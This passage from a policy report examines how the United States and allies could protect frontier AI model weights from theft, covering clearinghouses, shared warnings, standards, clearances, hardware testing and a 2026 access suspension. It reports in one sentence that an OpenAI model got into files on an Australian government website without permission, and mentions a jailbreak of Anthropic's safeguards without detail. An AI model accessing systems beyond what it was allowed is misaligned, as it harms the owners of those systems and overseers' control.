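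Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but accepted that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. That is a fair assessment of a programme only a few months old. Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Someone, often an unpaid volunteer, has to write each repair, and each operator then has to test it and install it on machines that may be in the middle of a training run.

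A central collection of unfixed flaws is also an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. The danger is greatest between the day a report arrives and the day most users have installed the patch. If Gold Eagle received 100 serious flaws a week and each took four weeks to fix, it would hold about 400 usable flaws at any time. Halving the time to fix them would halve that number. Gold Eagle should share the technical details of each flaw only with the people fixing it, and delete them from shared systems once the patch is widely installed.

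## What closer allied cooperation could add, and what stands in its way

The Five Eyes agencies already share reports about hackers and publish joint advice. Some researchers want allied governments to do much more, up to building frontier models together. Closer cooperation could fill gaps that a company can't close alone, but it would also let more people access the models and learn how companies protect them.

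### Plans for an alliance

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies jointly pay for the largest training clusters. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter jet programme, which the United States leads and which gives allies that contribute more greater access to technology, and earlier. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Allies would either use the finished model through a central API or have the weights sent to a licensed company or agency in their own country, with monitoring to prevent copying. The US government would probably make the final decisions, though allies could object or withdraw.

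Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on five of seven properties, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. He also admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The rankings are his own judgement. The security ranking seems fair as long as the weights stay at a single American cluster, but if six countries each had a licensed copy, attackers would have six more targets. He also argues that frontier training will soon cost more than almost any company can afford, but this argument is weaker for now because companies are still paying for the largest clusters themselves.

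Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose a less centralised plan in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The plan has three circles of cooperation. A small core, starting with the British and American government institutes that test AI models, would study what hostile states could do with frontier AI and develop countermeasures. A larger circle would bring in the countries that make chips and other essential parts, possibly including China. The widest would share scientific findings with everyone else.

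Zelikow and colleagues say that choosing members for the core is a separate question from where to build data centres, so their plan helps to protect weights only indirectly. They also say that extending the core to the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", because that partnership grew out of cooperation on signals intelligence. They think the Five Eyes would mainly contribute its long experience of building trust and catching spies across borders.

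Governments could also help developers in smaller ways, without a joint cluster or a new alliance.

### Early warning to developers

A government warning is most useful to an AI developer when another state is already inside its network with a valid password, since the developer's own monitoring may not distinguish the intruder from an employee. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that the US government should share its intelligence and security expertise with AI companies. The Five Eyes already warn companies, so closer cooperation would mainly get warnings to them faster.

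Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning draws on reports from three agencies and each agency takes four days to approve release. If the NSA asks them one after another, approval takes 12 days. A thief sending 100 kilobytes a second could copy a well-compressed trillion-weight model in about 17 days. The agencies could instead agree in advance that details such as internet addresses and dates will go to named people at frontier developers unless the supplying agency objects within 12 hours.

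Each country would lose some control over its own reports, and the country with the best sources would risk the most. Even with an agreement, the agencies could not warn of an operation that none of them had noticed.

### A common security standard

Thieves can choose which copy of the weights to steal. If a developer's American sites meet SL4 but its Australian site meets only SL2, the weights are about as secure as the Australian site. A common standard would make such differences visible and let a company use one certificate in all five countries.

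The five countries already do something like this for computer products under the Common Criteria, in which governments accept each other's security certificates but generally have to do so only at the lower levels of assurance. For AI sites, a government would probably accept a foreign certificate for SL3 long before it accepted one for SL5.

Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on compatible AI security standards that would make it easier to recognise good practice, according to the UK Cabinet Office. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) also calls for compatible standards among allies. A shared standard would require the United States to trust foreign inspectors. Its partners would probably have to accept a text written mostly by Americans, since RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already done much of the drafting. Companies also would not have to comply unless a law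 or a contract required it. The five governments might settle on the weakest version that all of them can accept.

### Recognising each other's clearances

Government vetting can reveal links to a foreign intelligence service that a company's own checks would miss. If the United States accepted British vetting, a developer could employ a cleared British engineer at a site near London without a second investigation. Five Eyes agencies already place staff in each other's offices, and their governments confirm clearances to one another for official visits and defence contracts. Extending this to AI companies would mean letting their staff into a system built for officials and defence contractors.

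Each country would have to tell the others about doubts about its own citizens, which privacy law may restrict, and accept the consequences of the others' mistakes. For example, American officials relied on British vetting when they let Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, join the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the project. But several of the other spies were American, so refusing foreign clearances wouldn't have kept the bomb secret.

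Recognition also doesn't help the many AI engineers who aren't citizens of any of the five countries. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the best people in the field come from all over the world, and that they will want to believe their work protects more than one country.

### Shared testing of hardware

A joint laboratory could look for tampered chips, altered firmware and design flaws that affect every buyer. Britain tried a national version in 2010, when the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British clearances examined its equipment. By 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. A laboratory for AI hardware would need a reliable way to check this from the start.

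Sharing inspection work could lower each country's costs. If a reliable check of 10,000 chips requires examining about 2,060, five countries could examine 412 each, but only if they draw the chips from one shared pool. If an attacker altered only the chips going to a site in Sydney, inspecting chips in Ottawa wouldn't help.

Chip makers would have to show their designs to foreign officials. The agencies would have to report every flaw they found, including some they might prefer to keep for their own spying. Even then, the laboratory could easily miss a dormant back door.

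### Joint exercises

Joint exercises are cheap and could start within months. The United States has regularly run Cyber Storm, a large exercise, with foreign partners since 2006, and ministers from the five countries have compared lessons from national exercises on AI emergencies.

A useful scenario to practise would be a cross-border theft. An intruder in an American cluster is sending a 144-gigabyte file of compressed weights through a server in Sydney at one megabyte a second, and Australian analysts notice first. If the developer takes 30 hours to cut the connection, the thief gets 108 gigabytes. If practice reduces this to six hours, the thief gets about 22.

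To take part honestly in an exercise, companies have to reveal weaknesses to governments and perhaps to competitors. The agencies are unlikely to use their best hacking methods in front of companies, so an exercise would be better at testing whether participants know whom to call and what they are legally allowed to do than at testing defences against an OC5 operation.

### Joint attribution and response

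Attribution means saying publicly who carried out an attack. When several countries do it together, the accused state can't easily dismiss the claim as one rival's propaganda, and joint sanctions are harder to avoid than one country's. The countries hope this will deter further attacks.

Allied responses to Chinese hacking have a mixed record. In July 2021 the United States and many allies blamed China for a wave of break-ins through Microsoft's email software. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon already had access to some American infrastructure by then and kept it for years afterwards. In March 2024 Britain and the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese hacking. New Zealand condemned a hack of its own parliament but imposed no sanctions, because it had no general law allowing them.

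Joint attribution would require each country to reveal some evidence and risk retaliation, a serious risk for Australia and New Zealand because China is their largest trading partner. Sanctions costing a state $5 billion are unlikely to deter it from stealing a model it values at $100 billion, and no response can recover the stolen weights. Attribution is therefore useful mainly because other developers learn which attacker to look for.

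### An American model in a British or Australian data centre

An American developer that wants to serve its best model from a rented site near London or Sydney has to consider American law first, because sending weights abroad is an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. But the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, so the developer should get the department's position in writing before moving anything.

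AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, has led Washington to exempt much defence trade with approved companies in the other two countries from licensing. A commercial chat model isn't normally a defence product, so the exemption wouldn't normally cover it. Reclassifying the model as one could make cooperation harder. Zelikow and colleagues warn that American arms export rules are bound to obstruct work across several countries.

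The host country has its own rules. In Britain, buying a company that runs a data centre may require government approval, though renting space in one usually doesn't. Australia's infrastructure law covers some data centres, and their operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. As a last resort, the Australian government can send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to deal with an attack. This could save the site, but it would also let a non-American intelligence agency into a system that holds American model weights.

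The technician who replaces a broken server in London or Sydney wouldn't normally need a government clearance, since the weights aren't classified, so the developer would have to require private vetting in its contract with the cloud provider. A few local managers would need British or Australian clearances to receive secret warnings. The developer should require attested, registered machines and a cap on outbound data, and keep the encryption-key server in the United States. It should also test the site's security, but only with written permission from the cloud provider and the landlord, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in both countries.

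If thieves got in through the landlord's cooling contractor and copied the model's weights, the developer would answer to its customers, and to American regulators for any security promise it had broken. The cloud provider would answer to the developer, but only up to the limit in their contract. If that limit were $50 million and the theft cost the developer $1 billion, the developer would bear the other $950 million. The landlord might owe the developer nothing, because its contract is with the cloud provider. Local police would lead the investigation, and the FBI would need their cooperation to get evidence from the site.

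Nobody in this chain is clearly accountable for harm to the public. Privacy law wouldn't require a report in either country if the thieves took no personal data, and Australia's infrastructure law may not cover the site. The contract should therefore name one company that must report a theft to both governments within 24 hours. Belfield's licensing scheme would be better still, because one licensed organisation in each country would be responsible for that country's copy of the weights, and inspectors could check on that organisation.

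### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer but kept its other models available. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

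The cause was a jailbreak, and nobody had stolen the weights. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). These partners were selected organisations inside the United States, so allies still had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Anthropic promised to work with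 the government on security for future models, and that the department kept the right to bring back the licensing requirement.

An order like this would be very disruptive for a site abroad. The developer in the example would have had to cut off its British or Australian staff's access to the model the same evening, and perhaps stop serving it altogether. If the site had 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each and nothing else to run, 18 idle days would have cost $86.4 million. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer that can separate users and staff by nationality could keep at least part of its service running.

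In Britain, Oxford researchers used the episode to argue for more independence, telling Parliament that the country can't rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*. They had a second example three months later, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute's director had already told a parliamentary committee that it didn't have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

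British officials played down the request. But the same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. An American model can evidently harm allies whether or not they have tested it.

By October the British institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the access would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that testing would continue, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

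The American position is partly reasonable. Every new group of users gives attackers another way to reach a model, and a short delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before others can exploit them. But British hospitals and Australian banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they need that time too. Nothing public suggests that either dispute has reduced the sharing of secret intelligence. Still, an ally might understandably hesitate to spend years on a joint arrangement that Washington could suspend with one letter.

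### More people, rival interests and unequal means

Cooperation adds people who could betray a secret. If each custodian of the weights has a 1% chance of being a spy, adding 50 at an allied site to the 50 at home raises the chance of at least one spy from 39% to 63%. That risk is tolerable if no custodian can copy the weights without help from others, but a single person can still pass on a description of the defences. Joint teams should therefore see only the part of the system they work on.

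The need to protect secret sources also limits what allies tell companies. When a warning combines intelligence from several countries, the most cautious agency decides how much detail a company gets. A larger partnership may therefore release less of its intelligence, even if it collects more.

Allies also compete with each other. Britain and Australia both want data centres, and either could be tempted to promise developers lighter security rules than the other. American developers may not want to describe their weaknesses to officials whose governments also fund local AI companies. Access restrictions could increase this rivalry. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) calls European scepticism about dependence on the United States a legitimate response to an imbalance that has built up over time. If allies respond by building more frontier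 models of their own, they will depend less on Washington, but there will also be more model weights to protect.

The five countries also have very different resources. New Zealand, with about five million people, can't staff a hardware laboratory and a round-the-clock warning centre on the American scale. If every country had the same duties, the smaller ones would do poor work. New Zealand could instead send two or three engineers to a joint laboratory and receive all of its results.

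### Choosing a forum

Most non-US makers of advanced AI hardware are based outside the Five Eyes. Belfield lists ASML in the Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, along with companies in Japan and South Korea and, above all, the chip maker TSMC in Taiwan. Some of the largest planned data centres are also outside the Five Eyes, including a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

Pax Silica, a newer American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, covers more of this ground. Ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within days. Canada, New Zealand and Taiwan weren't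 among the ten.

The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the declaration calls protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and mentions theft by hostile actors. The declaration also sets up working groups, including one on security. Neither news report mentions inspections or a minimum security level for data centres, so for now the declaration mainly gives its signatories a way to negotiate them.

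| Forum | What it suits | Important absences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Testing models, clearing staff for a particular site | All other hosts and chip-making countries | Either government can stop it |
| Five Eyes | Secret warnings | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Gulf hosts | Little control over the supply chain |
| G7 | Common principles | Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Gulf hosts | No permanent staff or intelligence network of its own |
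| NATO | Exercises, response to sabotage | Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Gulf hosts | All 32 members have to agree |
| Pax Silica | Supply chains, rules for hosts | Taiwan, Canada and New Zealand, at the November signing | Too varied a membership for sharing secrets |

Britain and the United States have the most to build on as a pair. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes an agreement between the two countries' AI institutes to share information and exchange expert staff. Their later Technology Prosperity Deal covers AI and research security, among other subjects, according to BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*. Two countries can also move faster than a larger group. But neither agreement prevented the dispute over testing in September, so a new one should specify how much notice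 a government must give before cutting off access, and what happens to model weights already in the other country.

NATO would be more useful against sabotage than theft. Its members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their duty of collective defence, but they are unlikely to invoke it over secretly copied files. The G7 has the advantage of including Japan, and it has already produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. It could endorse a security standard, but another body would have to write the standard and check that companies follow it.

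No single forum suits all six measures. The Five Eyes should handle secret warnings, because the channels and the trust already exist. Security clearances matter most between the United States and the country hosting a given site. Hardware testing depends more on Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands than on New Zealand. Gulf states that host data centres could accept inspections and receive warnings without seeing the intelligence behind them.

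Some allies are also organising without the United States. In autumn 2026 a group of 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed but Britain didn't. Such a group can't secure model weights stored in American data centres. But several of its members host American companies' computers or would like to, and they could agree to set the same conditions for hosting them, such as prompt notice of any breach. A developer looking for cheap power would then have less to gain by choosing the country with the least demanding conditions.
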